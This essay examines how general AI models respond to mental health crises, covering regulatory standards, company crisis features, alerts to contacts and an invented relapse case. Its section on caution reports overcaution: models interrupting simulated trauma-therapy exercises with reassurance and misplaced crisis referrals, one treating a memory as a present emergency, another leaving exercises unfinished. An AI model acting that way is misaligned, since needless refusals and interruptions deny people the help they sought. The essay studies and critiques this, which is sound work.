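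When rules depend only on what companies claim about their chatbots, companies have a reason to change the label, as Earkick did in Illinois. Relabeling is much less effective if the rules also depend on how many people use the chatbot. But someone has to choose the thresholds, and researchers can't yet say what failure rate is acceptable.

The graded standard fits the evidence best of the three. It would require every widely used assistant to be competent at something like first aid, and reserve treatment for products with evidence that they can provide it. Existing laws on companion chatbots contain parts of such a standard, but their definitions make it unclear which assistants they cover.

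### When caution does harm

If requirements penalize only dangerous replies, companies will make their assistants refuse or give only a phone number, and either response can end the conversation. Claude seems to rarely refuse harmless questions outright. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of benign requests on these subjects. Referrals that come too early or replace a conversation are harder to count than refusals.

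BN and colleagues make the boldest case against caution. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and two open-weight models, Qwen 3.5 122B and GPT-OSS-20B, on 250 moments from simulated prolonged exposure therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. In this treatment, a patient retells a traumatic memory and stays with the distress until the memory becomes less distressing. A therapist who keeps steering the patient back to safety can prevent this from happening.

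Three other language models judged the replies. Nearly all the replies acknowledged the patient's distress, but many then interrupted the exercise. Between 34% and 42% of replies from Claude, Qwen and Gemini contained the phrase "you are safe". The judges flagged 274 cases in which a model inappropriately brought up a crisis line or emergency services. In 49 cases, Gemini treated a memory as a present emergency. When a patient recalled a hostage-taking, for example, it told them to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

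The most dramatic result is for the cases labelled "imminent risk", where three of the four models scored only 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness and Claude scored 0.72. But there were only six such cases, each rated by three judges, so 0.33 means six favourable verdicts out of 18 and 0.72 means thirteen. A second table in the same paper lists Claude's score as 0.33 instead of 0.72. The label is also doubtful, because it was meant for acute suicidal thoughts or self-harm but was also applied to the hostage memory. The language model that sorted the cases may have mistaken a memory for a present danger, the same error the researchers criticise in Gemini.

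The team then gave the models 146 exercises in questioning unhelpful thoughts, a standard part of CBT. All four did well. In another 29 exercises, the researchers added signs of distress, such as thoughts of self-harm, to problems like housework or sleep.

| | Moments in trauma therapy with a misplaced crisis referral | CBT exercises with added distress: replies flagged for safety content |
|---|---|---|
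| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 31% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 83 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 139 | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50 | 0% |

The models' results nearly reversed between BN and colleagues' two experiments, although the researchers write that both show the same failures and rank the models identically. Claude hardly ever inserted crisis referrals in the trauma sessions but was the only model flagged for safety content in the CBT exercises, while Gemini and Qwen did the opposite. GPT-OSS instead left many exercises unfinished. The researchers attribute this to safety training but did not test other explanations.

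Claude's CBT responses that were counted as failures may also have been good practice. Claude typically acknowledged the mention of self-harm, completed the exercise and asked about the person's safety. Its instructions were to leave out crisis resources unless danger was imminent, but many therapists would want to ask about safety. A chatbot that ignored such a remark would lose marks under VERA-MH, the test with simulated users.

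The study does not establish either claim in its title, that safety training causes these replies or that they are clinically harmful. The researchers did not compare the same model with and without safety training, and Claude, which has also had safety training, mostly avoided the problem in the trauma sessions. Showing clinical harm would have required patients, or at least clinicians to judge the replies. The three AI judges agreed poorly, with one rating 90% of replies appropriate and another 52%.

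Some models have safety habits that clash with exposure therapy, and a test that rewards only reassurance and referrals will miss this. The APA also warns that chatbots can reinforce reassurance-seeking in people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. General assistants should therefore be tested for both excessive refusal and excessive compliance. Anthropic has offered $5 million for independent tests of users' wellbeing and asks applicants to measure both.

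### What the companies do now

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say their assistants do not provide professional care, but train them to respond to distress. The companies differ mainly in what happens after the assistant detects a crisis.

ChatGPT encourages people to contact helplines or emergency services, and since May 2026 it has also been able to alert someone they know. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that an adult can name one other adult, who must accept within a week. If software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation. A trained reviewer then decides, ideally within an hour, whether to send a short alert, which gives the general reason but no part of the chat. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, shared workspaces for businesses and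 universities do not have the feature.

People have to set up ChatGPT's crisis feature before they need it. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reports that setting it up could be difficult for someone already in crisis.

Claude relies on helplines instead. A separate detector displays a banner with services in the user's country, and Anthropic says in *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* that it would rather show the banner unnecessarily than miss someone. The banner also offers a five-minute safety plan from Koko, now a nonprofit that builds mental health tools. The plan lists a person's warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Anthropic sends no conversations to Koko or the helplines. Under Anthropic's protocol, Claude should also remain supportive while it encourages human contact. Claude can end some abusive conversations,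 but Anthropic has told it not to do so when users may harm themselves or others, according to Tech.co's *Claude AI Can Now Terminate Dangerous Interactions*.

Gemini offers a one-touch way to call, text or chat with a crisis line, and keeps it visible for the rest of the conversation. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) also say in *An update on our mental health work* that Google trains Gemini to distinguish gently between a person's experience and objective fact rather than agree with false beliefs. Google has promised helplines $30 million over three years, which addresses the extra demand that successful referrals place on them.

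The companies differ most on minors. Anthropic bars under-18s from Claude.ai and closes accounts it confirms are theirs. Google lets minors use Gemini but tries to stop it from acting as a companion or using language that simulates intimacy. OpenAI offers a teen version of ChatGPT and parental controls. Parents cannot read their children's chats by default, but OpenAI may alert them if human reviewers find signs of serious self-harm.

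Outside tests give reason to doubt how well some of this works. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covered a report that the alerts had not worked as promised. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media had found failures in five key areas. Claude did better on crises, where Common Sense Media (2026) found that it showed crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back, but the group still advised teenagers against using it for support.

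### Who else should know?

A helpline number leaves the decision with the user. An alert to a relative or the police takes some of it away, so mistakes matter more. They will happen in both directions. Suppose 1% of the 1.5 million ChatGPT users with possible signs of suicidal planning have named a trusted contact, and half of the resulting flags are false. If reviewers judge 90% of cases correctly:

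flags to review = 1,500,000 × 0.01 = 15,000 a week

false alerts sent = 7,500 × 0.1 = 750

real dangers not passed on = 7,500 × 0.1 = 750

Promising human review does little good without enough reviewers. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 2,500 hours a week, or about 63 full-time staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny review team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

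The harm of a false alert depends on who gets it. A friend the user chose may phone to ask how they are, but an alert to parents could expose a teenager to punishment in an unsafe home. OpenAI says it shares only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager, which is sensible but does not remove that risk. An option to name another trusted adult, such as a grandparent or school counsellor, might help.

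Police visits carry the greatest risk. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown. In 2025, OpenAI's policy was to refer threats to other people but not self-harm. The public cannot judge whether 200 is too many or too few without knowing how many referrals were justified and what happened to the people involved.

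Keeping everything private also has risks. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told a chatbot, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts, and who later died. An alert might have helped someone in her position. But people who hide their distress from everyone close to them are probably among the least likely to name a contact, and if they expect the assistant to tell someone, they may stop confiding in it too.

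The fairest arrangement is for companies to ask all adults early on, when they are calm, whether they want to name an emergency contact, and to tell them exactly what would trigger an alert. Companies should call the police only when danger is specific and immediate, and publish how often their alerts are wrong.

### A relapse and a hint

An invented case shows what each of the three views implies. Marcus, 34, has been in recovery from opioid addiction for eight months. Late one evening he opens a general assistant. The last column assumes that the assistant's developer makes no health claims but has a billion users.

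| What Marcus writes | Decline therapeutic roles | Give competent support | Graded standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has used again tonight and feels like a fraud in his recovery group | Says it cannot counsel him; suggests his clinic and his group | Asks how he feels physically; responds without blame; asks what led up to it | Must check for signs of overdose; may listen and help him contact his clinic, but not run a course of treatment |
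| He is alone and can hardly stay awake | Tells him to call emergency services now | The same | The same |
| Paramedics have checked him and left. His sister would finally get some rest if he weren't around | Gives a crisis line | Asks directly whether he is thinking of suicide; keeps talking while he decides whom to contact | Must ask directly and offer a one-touch call |
| He won't ring a helpline, because last time he gave up waiting | Suggests a text line or another service | Asks what would make it easier; helps him write to his sister | Must offer another route to a person; alerts his trusted contact if he has one and reviewers agree |
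| The next day, in a new chat: how does he sign his car over to his sister? | Explains the paperwork | Explains it, and asks about last night if it has a record | Must connect the question with last night and check on him first |

The three views lead to the same response to the medical emergency and differ most over the first message. Marcus has just said that he feels like a fraud in his group, so sending him back to it may end the conversation before he mentions that he is drowsy and alone. An assistant that declines to counsel him could still ask about his breathing and alertness, and any version of that policy should require it to do so.

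The fourth row shows the risk of the supportive approach. If Marcus enjoys talking to the assistant, he may talk to it until morning and contact nobody else. In addition to user ratings, developers should therefore measure how often such conversations lead users to contact another person.

Judging by the companies' published policies, all three assistants would respond to the remark about his sister if they recognised it as a hint. ChatGPT would encourage him to seek help and could start the process of alerting his contact. Claude would stay supportive while a banner offered helplines and Koko's safety plan, which he could fill in while waiting for someone to answer. The banner would then not reappear for about two hours, although Claude could repeat the information in its replies. Gemini would keep its crisis button on the screen.

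The question about the car is harder. OpenAI describes a way to carry a warning into a new chat, but Anthropic and Google describe no equivalent in these policies. None of the three companies says what its assistant should do when an opening message mentions a relapse. Addiction clinicians could write that guidance and a set of test conversations fairly quickly. The tests would also show whether an assistant asks about overdose before it offers sympathy.
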